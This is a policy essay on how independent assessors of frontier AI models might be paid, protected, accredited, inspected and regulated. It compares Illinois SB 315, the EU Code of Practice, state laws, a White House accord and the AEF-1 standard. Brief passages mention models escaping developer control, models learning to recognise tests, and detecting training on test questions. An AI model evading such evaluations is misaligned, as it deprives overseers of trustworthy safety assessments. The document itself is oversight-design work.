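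If the developer blocks a report, the assessor should be free to resign publicly and warn people not to rely on its earlier conclusions. US-listed companies must announce an auditor's resignation, and the departing auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of any disagreements. An AI assessor could promise to publish a similar letter that reveals no trade secrets.

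Some findings are too urgent to wait for publication. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act offers a model. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management does not deal with it, the auditor must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within another business day. A contract between an AI developer and its assessor could create the same duty for an imminent risk of mass casualties or a model that has escaped the developer's control, and could name the government body that receives the report. The list of triggers should be short, because a developer that expects the assessor to report every problem to the government will share less.

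Finally, the developer should promise not to suspend accounts, sue or end access early in response to good-faith work. Brundage and colleagues note that terms of service written to deter misuse can also threaten people who test models honestly. A contract can protect the assessor during the current engagement, but only a law could stop the developer from excluding the assessor from its next model.

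### How much an assessor should pay for mistakes

An assessor that can never lose a lawsuit has less reason to be careful. Suppose the assessor in the invented case could save $300,000 by skipping its hardest tests, but this would add five percentage points to the chance that it misses a problem and a court later finds it careless. If the contract caps its liability at its $2 million annual fee, skipping the tests costs it only $100,000 on average, so it gains by skipping them. With a $10 million cap, the average cost rises to $500,000, so it does better to run the tests.

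Unlimited liability, by contrast, could deter even careful assessors. If a model causes $1 billion of damage and there is a 1% chance that a court wrongly blames a careful assessor for all of it, the average cost is $10 million, five times the annual fee. A sensible assessor would refuse the job. Brundage and colleagues fear this outcome because the riskiest systems most need outside assessment. They also note that a developer might sue over an honest report that lowers its share price.

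They therefore favour a targeted "safe harbour", a legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow accepted practice. They also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. The law could avoid this gap by treating lawsuits from developers differently from lawsuits by victims. It could bar developers from suing over good-faith findings, as Section 10A does for auditors' reports to the SEC. Victims could still sue a careless assessor, with damages capped at several years of the assessor's fees. The assessor would have to carry insurance up to that cap, and the developer would be liable for the rest. The cap should not apply to an assessor who knowingly hides a danger.

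### Whether a named auditor does better work

An assessor's staff may feel more responsible if one of them has to sign the report, but the evidence from financial auditing is mixed on whether signatures improve the work.

The best-known supporting study, Carcello and Li's *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), examined a British rule that made the partner in charge sign the audit report. According to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, the study found that audits improved after the rule, with fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Auditors also qualified their opinions more often and charged more. The rule came in during the financial crisis, which could have made auditors stricter anyway, but Carcello and Li also compared British companies with similar ones abroad. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature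 Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that British financial analysts also had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved.

Results elsewhere are weaker. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied a signature rule in the Netherlands in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* lists their study among three that found no significant change on most measures, and lists three others, including Carcello and Li's, that found improvements.

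In the US, the PCAOB requires audit firms to name the partner in a public filing. Audits improved at about the same time, but a study described in CPA Practice Advisor (2019) found that the rule had little, if anything, to do with the improvement. The study separated the rule's effect from the general trend by using two control groups, one of which was large companies that had disclosed their partners early. The researchers suggest that American auditors already faced such strict regulation and so many lawsuits that publishing a name added little.

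If they are right, a signature might have more effect in AI, where assessors face few other penalties. That is a guess, but requiring one takes almost no effort. The lead assessor should sign, and should have the right to refuse.

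## Accrediting, inspecting and regulating the assessors

Lead assessors have more reason to be careful about signing a report if somebody may later check their work and stop them from signing another. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this for financial auditors, but nobody does it for AI assessors. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, but neither its law nor the other main rules for frontier AI provide for anyone to inspect the auditors' work.

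### Tools for checking an assessor

#### Accreditation

Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an assessor is fit to do a defined kind of work. In most industries it follows the ISO/IEC 17000 family of standards. The accreditor reviews the applicant's procedures and staff records, visits its offices and watches its people carry out a real assessment. It then accredits the applicant for a stated scope, such as measuring lead in drinking water. After that, it returns at intervals and does a full reassessment at least every five years.

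The standard that applies depends on the work.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | The body that accredits AI assessors |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Teams that measure dangerous capabilities |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify or validate claims | Reviewers of a developer's safety report |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditors of a developer's procedures |
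| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | Anyone who certifies a particular model |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Providers of proficiency tests | Whoever sets planted-fault tests for assessors |

Anyone relying on an accredited assessor should check what the accreditation covers. Since 2025, for example, ISO/IEC 42006 has set extra requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, which are a developer's procedures for controlling its AI work. A developer could hold a certificate from a properly accredited firm without any outsider having tested its model. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system while PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

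A testing laboratory must show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results and compare them with other laboratories' results. A laboratory that tests water can do this with a reference sample that contains a known amount of lead. AI assessors have no reference sample with a known level of danger, and the nearest substitute is a model with planted faults.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators prove their skills in independent proficiency tests. One of these skills is recognising when the evidence does not support a conclusion. An examiner could test this skill by giving candidates a case with too little data and seeing whether they decline to give an opinion.

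Brundage and colleagues want a special accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. A firm endorsed only for cybersecurity could not sign a conclusion about biological weapons.

Accreditation is weak protection if nobody checks the accredited bodies afterwards. After the PIP breast implant scandal, joint teams assessed medical device certifiers that EU states had formally designated, and found breaches at every one they assessed.

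#### Repeat tests by a second assessor

In Gujarat, engineers caught false pollution reports by repeating a random fifth of the readings. An overseer of AI assessors could hire another assessor to repeat part of an evaluation, but would have to interpret the results more cautiously. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system may answer the same prompt differently between runs, by chance or because someone has updated the model or changed its settings.

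Suppose the original assessor reports that amateurs using a model completed 12 of 120 practice attacks, or 10%. A second team gets 7 of 40, or 17.5%. Chance alone would often produce a gap of this size. If the second team instead gets 12 of 40, or 30%, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

If a second team's results differ from the original assessor's, the overseer should read both teams' records before punishing anyone. The original assessor may not have been dishonest, because the second team may simply have written better prompts.

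Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of approved assessors to review disputed findings. Its members would have had no part in the original evaluation and would be paid from a common fund. The idea comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. A panel that mainly hears disputes would probably correct overly harsh findings more often than overly lenient ones, since a developer has no reason to contest a report that is too favorable. The overseer should therefore also pick some evaluations at random to be repeated.

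#### Inspection of working papers

An AI assessor's working papers would include the test plan, prompts, code, transcripts, drafts and correspondence with the developer. An inspector could use them to check whether the assessor ran every test in the report, stopped testing while scores were still rising, or dropped a finding after the developer complained. Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to record their plan before testing and justify any later change. Those records would make such inspections much easier.

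AI has so few frontier developers that an overseer could inspect every audit. Six developers, each audited twice a year, would produce 12 audits, whereas the PCAOB examined parts of 780 in 2025. Logothetis recalled accounting firms concentrating on tidying the few files that inspectors were likely to choose. AI assessors could not do this if every audit were inspected.

Inspectors need to see the assessor's working papers, but a developer may refuse to let the assessor take any files away. The developer could keep a sealed copy of the papers on its own servers while the overseer keeps a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the files.

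#### Loss of licence

An overseer's strongest penalty is to stop an assessor from working. In the invented case, the assessor gains about $1.1 million on average by keeping quiet about a serious problem. Its total revenue is $12 million a year, of which it keeps 30%, or $3.6 million. Five years of that profit are worth

$3.6 million × (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) / 0.1 ≈ $13.6 million

If an assessor could permanently lose its licence for staying silent, honesty would be more profitable once the chance of losing it exceeded about 8%, even if nobody ever sued. If the penalty were a one-year suspension, which would cost the assessor about $3.3 million in present value, the chance of suspension would have to exceed about a third.

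The threat of punishment works only if assessors believe it. A criminal indictment destroyed Arthur Andersen in 2002, reducing the number of giant audit firms from five to four. Three years later, the US Justice Department let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of prosecuting it, and many observers thought the department feared losing another firm.

AI has even fewer specialists to spare. An overseer therefore needs penalties that don't close an assessor, such as withdrawing a single endorsement, barring one person from signing reports, or requiring an outsider to review every report for a year.

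### The proposal for an AI version of the PCAOB

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit organisation modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They chose a non-profit over a government agency partly so that it could keep pace with the private sector. Several of them work for organisations that it would oversee, but they would also benefit from a wider market for audits.

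Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar body, which could be independent or part of a regulator. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, check assessors' security, and judge whether their requests for information are proportionate to the risk. A separate arbitrator would settle disputes about access with binding decisions. Such arbitration would be very useful to an assessor whose only remedy today is to complain in its report.

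#### Funding and staffing

Developers could pay for the overseer through a compulsory levy. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly requires each large frontier developer to pay its share of what the state spends on administering the law. If lawmakers added inspections of auditors to the state's duties, the same charge could fund them.

An invented budget illustrates the scale. Thirty staff at a full cost of $300,000 each would come to $9 million a year. Paying outside specialists to repeat part of each of the 12 audits, at $250,000 per audit, would add $3 million. The $12 million total is about 3% of the PCAOB's 2026 budget. Split equally among six developers, it would be $2 million each. A levy in proportion to revenue would be fairer, because $2 million is trivial for Google but 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

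A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up than a levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money for assessments, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first capital. The forum's members are the companies being assessed, so they should have no say in how the fund spends the money. A developer could still stop contributing if it disliked the results, which is a good reason to replace the fund with a levy later.

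#### Whether developers or politicians would capture it

An overseer can lose its independence as easily as an assessor can. The unresolved dispute over the PCAOB's 2025 results began when a former insider suspected that the board had been too lenient with the largest firms.

An AI overseer could reduce this risk by limiting how many of its members come from developers and assessors, much as Congress allowed only two of the PCAOB's five board members to be accountants. Protecting members from political dismissal would also help, but is harder in the US. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the SEC needed good cause to dismiss PCAOB board members, which later made it easier for the SEC to replace most of the board.

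Kalkar and colleagues also warn that social ties between evaluators and developers' staff could produce an intellectual "monoculture". Inspectors from the same circle as the assessors they inspect may overlook the same problems, so some inspectors should come from other fields, even if they need to work with a technical colleague.

#### Whether it would be too slow

In 2003 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing standards. It did not replace the standard on confirming balances with banks until 2023, three years after Wirecard collapsed. A regulator of AI assessors would need to update its standards much faster, because a 20-year-old standard for testing AI would be useless.

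An overseer can keep test methods separate from its standards. The standards can permanently require assessors to keep full records, disclose their ties and report uncertainty, while a separate list of acceptable methods expires every six months unless the overseer renews it. Inspections can also start before the standards are complete, because an inspector doesn't need a detailed rulebook to find that an assessor reported a test that nobody ran.

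#### Whether enough experts exist

If the field has 300 full-time assessors, the 30 staff in the hypothetical budget would equal a tenth of it. Hiring them from among those assessors would reduce the supply of audits just as demand rises. Such a shortage can delay new regulation, as happened in Europe when a lack of medical device certifiers held up the reforms that followed the PIP breast implant scandal.

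The overseer could start with ten people and borrow specialists from government institutes in other countries, who have no commercial interest in a local assessor. It could give existing assessors provisional licences and start by inspecting those who work on the most dangerous systems. Some incompetent assessors would keep working for a year or two, but they already work without any inspection.

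#### Whether it is too early for standards

The best objection to overseeing assessors is that much of the knowledge needed to design the oversight does not yet exist, which Kalkar and colleagues concede even though they support it. If an overseer approves today's tests, assessors may keep using those tests after models have learned to recognise them. Licensing could also exclude newcomers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection, and that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places.

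These problems are a reason to delay standards for methods, but not standards for conduct. An assessor should not own shares in the developer or delete transcripts, however immature the science of AI evaluation is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the EU, already offers shared practices for third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but the document does not give anyone the power to inspect evaluators.

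### The rules in December 2026

The table compares six laws and voluntary commitments. The entries for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, are based on the account by SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | White House accord | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start in 2028 | Voluntary; in use | Laws; California's in force, New York's from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Voluntary; for assessors |
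| Who appoints | Developer | Developer | No appointment required | Developer | Not covered |
| Who pays | Developer, regardless of result | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Varies; never depends on result |
| Required expertise | Demonstrated competence, including experience of using frontier safety experts | Knowledge of the risk and experience in testing models | None | Not specified | Not covered |
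| Conflict rules | No financial interest in either direction; report lists conflicts | Independence; detailed criteria unfinished | None | "Independent", without a definition | Disclosure; no developer control over the work |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under security limits | Adequate access and usually at least 20 business days | None guaranteed | Not specified | Assessor seeks enough access and reports any shortfall |
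| Publication | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Reports go to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed | Developer summarises third parties' involvement | Report to a board committee; no duty to publish | Assessor controls its own public report |
| Oversight of the assessor | None | No licensing or routine inspection | None | None | None |
| Penalty | Developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None under the Code; fines under the EU's AI Act | Developer: up to $1 million; in New York up to $3 million for repeats | None | None |

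#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. It covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

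The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, but does not set a safety threshold. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore get a clean report.

The Act's provisions on conflicts of interest are also limited. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but the Act does not define "financial interest". Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, a consulting firm, on an evaluation practice. It is unclear whether such a partnership would disqualify a firm from auditing its partner. The Act also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client or how soon an auditor may take a job with a client.

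The auditor has a strong right to see documents, including unredacted versions of everything the Act requires the developer to publish. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and the Act does not require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers. An overseer created later might have little to inspect. Illinois could fix this by requiring a sealed copy of the working papers.

After the audit, the developer writes the public summary and redacts the report, though it must usually describe what kind of material it removed and why. The auditor does not have to confirm that the summary is fair, but the lead auditor must sign the report, which must name everyone who took part and describe the method.

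The penalty for skipping an audit is low. A developer risks at most $1 million for a first violation, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. Avoiding public embarrassment may be a stronger reason to comply than avoiding the penalty.

#### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They may do without these evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

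The definition of "qualified" matters because of the exception for developers whose search for a qualified evaluator fails. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts in June for a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be. If the office sets standards that too few evaluators can yet meet, more developers will be able to claim that their search failed.

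The EU's AI Act, the binding law that the Code helps developers follow, lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Commission could use this power to check an evaluator's results. It could also fine a developer that broke the Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 3% fine would threaten a large developer far more than anything in the Illinois law.

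#### California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois built on the same template as California and New York. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Cooley, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit.

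These two laws can still help a relying party because they require developers to disclose how they use third parties. If a developer discloses that it used none, a customer can ask why. But a developer could truthfully report that outsiders "were involved" after giving one consultant a few days with the model.

#### The White House accord

Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone's reports. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety".

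The companies may hire auditors a month before the standards for the audit exist. This is awkward because an auditor needs to know the requirements before starting. The companies will also set these standards themselves and could choose ones they already meet. An auditor hired early could use the month to object to weak standards, but should not help write the controls it will later assess.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the gaps are real. The published commitments also leave these questions open:

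- Which models, including unreleased ones, must the auditor examine?
- What may the auditor see, and for how long?
- When must the auditor finish, and who may read the report?
- What must happen to a model if the auditor finds that the controls don't work?

Each developer can answer these questions in its contract with the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. A developer that published such a contract would tell the public much more than one that only named its auditor.

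#### AEF-1

AEF-1 is the only one of the six written by assessors. As SecureBio applies it, the assessor chooses the methods, controls the analysis and discloses its funding. The assessor also asks for a version of the model without safety filters and says in its report if its access was insufficient. The developer can have confidential business information removed, but may not redact results to hide poor performance.

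These terms would have prevented some of the problems METR had when developers could veto its reports. But an assessor can adopt AEF-1 only if the developer accepts its terms, and the developer can choose another assessor who asks for less. SecureBio also lists no outside check on whether members follow the standard. A law or purchasing contract that required AEF-1 would keep developers from choosing weaker terms, and an overseer could check compliance.

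SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 in some ways. It keeps some test questions completely private and compares models' scores on the private and shared questions, which can reveal whether a developer has trained its model on the test.

### The debate over audit laws

American lawmakers have proposed or passed several other measures in 2025 and 2026. Many use the term "independent verification organization" for a licensed assessor. Kalkar and colleagues list these:

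| Measure | Stage in October 2026 | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No | Same agency keeps a register, from 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | No, voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five assessors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | No, only a study | Nobody yet |
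| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | No | State attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Twice a year for the largest developers | Department of Commerce |

Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors. California will approve assessors, though it does not require audits. If California's designation proves demanding enough, Illinois could accept only auditors who hold it.

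#### Federal law or voluntary commitments

President Trump argues that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. However, its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, according to Mascellino. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets developers decide when to use them.

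Supporters of two federal bills want to make audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a draft in June, and a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July. Both would have the federal government license the assessors, so developers would not have to deal with different assessors in every state.

The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI. Whether that helped would depend on the quality of the federal audits. Illinois law, by contrast, lets a developer follow federal rules in place of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict and include independent audits.

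A serious weakness of the draft is that it would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. In the earlier example, an assessor could save $300,000 by skipping its hardest tests. If it skipped them through carelessness rather than wilful misconduct, it would face no damages and would keep the savings unless the licensing body caught it. Immunity makes sense for honest reports, but extending it to careless work would make inspections much more important.

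#### Rare disasters or everyday harm

Anthropic has proposed a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that most federal and state measures concentrate on such disasters and on a few developers. They also want independent assessments of AI in ordinary use, such as tools that screen job applicants. Two of them work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and could gain from the added demand.

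A good result for a model does not show that a hospital or employer uses it safely. But skilled assessors are scarce, and an employer's mistake is usually easier to correct than a pandemic. A law could therefore require specialised public oversight for catastrophic risks and leave ordinary uses to existing regulators, who already understand hiring or medicine. Kalkar and colleagues accept that not every AI tool needs an outside assessor.

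#### Who would benefit from an audit

Developers may gain legal protection from passing an assessment. Connecticut lets companies that pass use the result as evidence in civil cases. This encourages companies to take part but also makes lenient assessors more valuable to them, so the state needs to inspect the few assessors it approves.

Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may be used against developers, as "roadmaps for regulators" and as evidence in lawsuits. It recommends that developers consider legal privilege, the right to keep some communications with lawyers secret. An auditor should check early that the developer is not using privilege to withhold the records the auditor most needs.

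Polls suggest that the public supports independent oversight. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University survey in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed. Fathom, which promotes licensed assessors, found that 67% of respondents had a positive impression of them. Neither result helps lawmakers choose between designs for that oversight, since few respondents can have had a view on who should inspect the assessor's files.

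### How the rules compare with evidence from other industries

The next table lists practices for which earlier failures or studies offer some support, and whether each rule requires them.

| Practice and where the evidence comes from | Illinois | EU Code | California and New York | Accord | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer picks the assessor (Gujarat) | No | No | No | No | No |
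| Pay does not depend on the result (Gujarat) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Someone repeats part of the work (Gujarat) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outsiders inspect the assessor's files (financial audits) | No | No | No | No | No |
| The assessor has relevant experience (factory audits) | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| The assessor tests the product as well as the paperwork (PIP) | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
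| Some tests are unannounced (PIP, Volkswagen) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Serious findings can lead to a penalty (Gujarat) | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

None of the six requires independent selection of assessors, repeat tests, inspection of files or unannounced tests. The European Commission could choose its own experts and repeat an evaluation, but does not have to. California and Connecticut will decide who may call themselves an approved assessor, although developers will still be free to choose among them.

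Illinois and AEF-1 ban pay that depends on the result, but that is only a small part of what changed in Gujarat. Under such a ban, a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different assessor the next year. The Gujarat researchers tested their measures together, so there is no evidence that this ban works on its own.

Illinois could add the missing checks to its existing scheme. The state would assign auditors from an approved list, pay another assessor to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests, and inspect every auditor's files. It could cover the cost by raising the fee that developers already owe. It has until January 2028, when the first audits are due to begin, to make these changes.

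A developer can arrange checks on its assessor before any law requires them. In the invented case, it could let its independent board committee choose the assessor and set aside $400,000, a fifth of the yearly fee, for another assessor to repeat some of the tests. It could also give a regulator or major customer the right to have an expert inspect the files. The contract should prevent the developer from cancelling these checks after it sees the findings.
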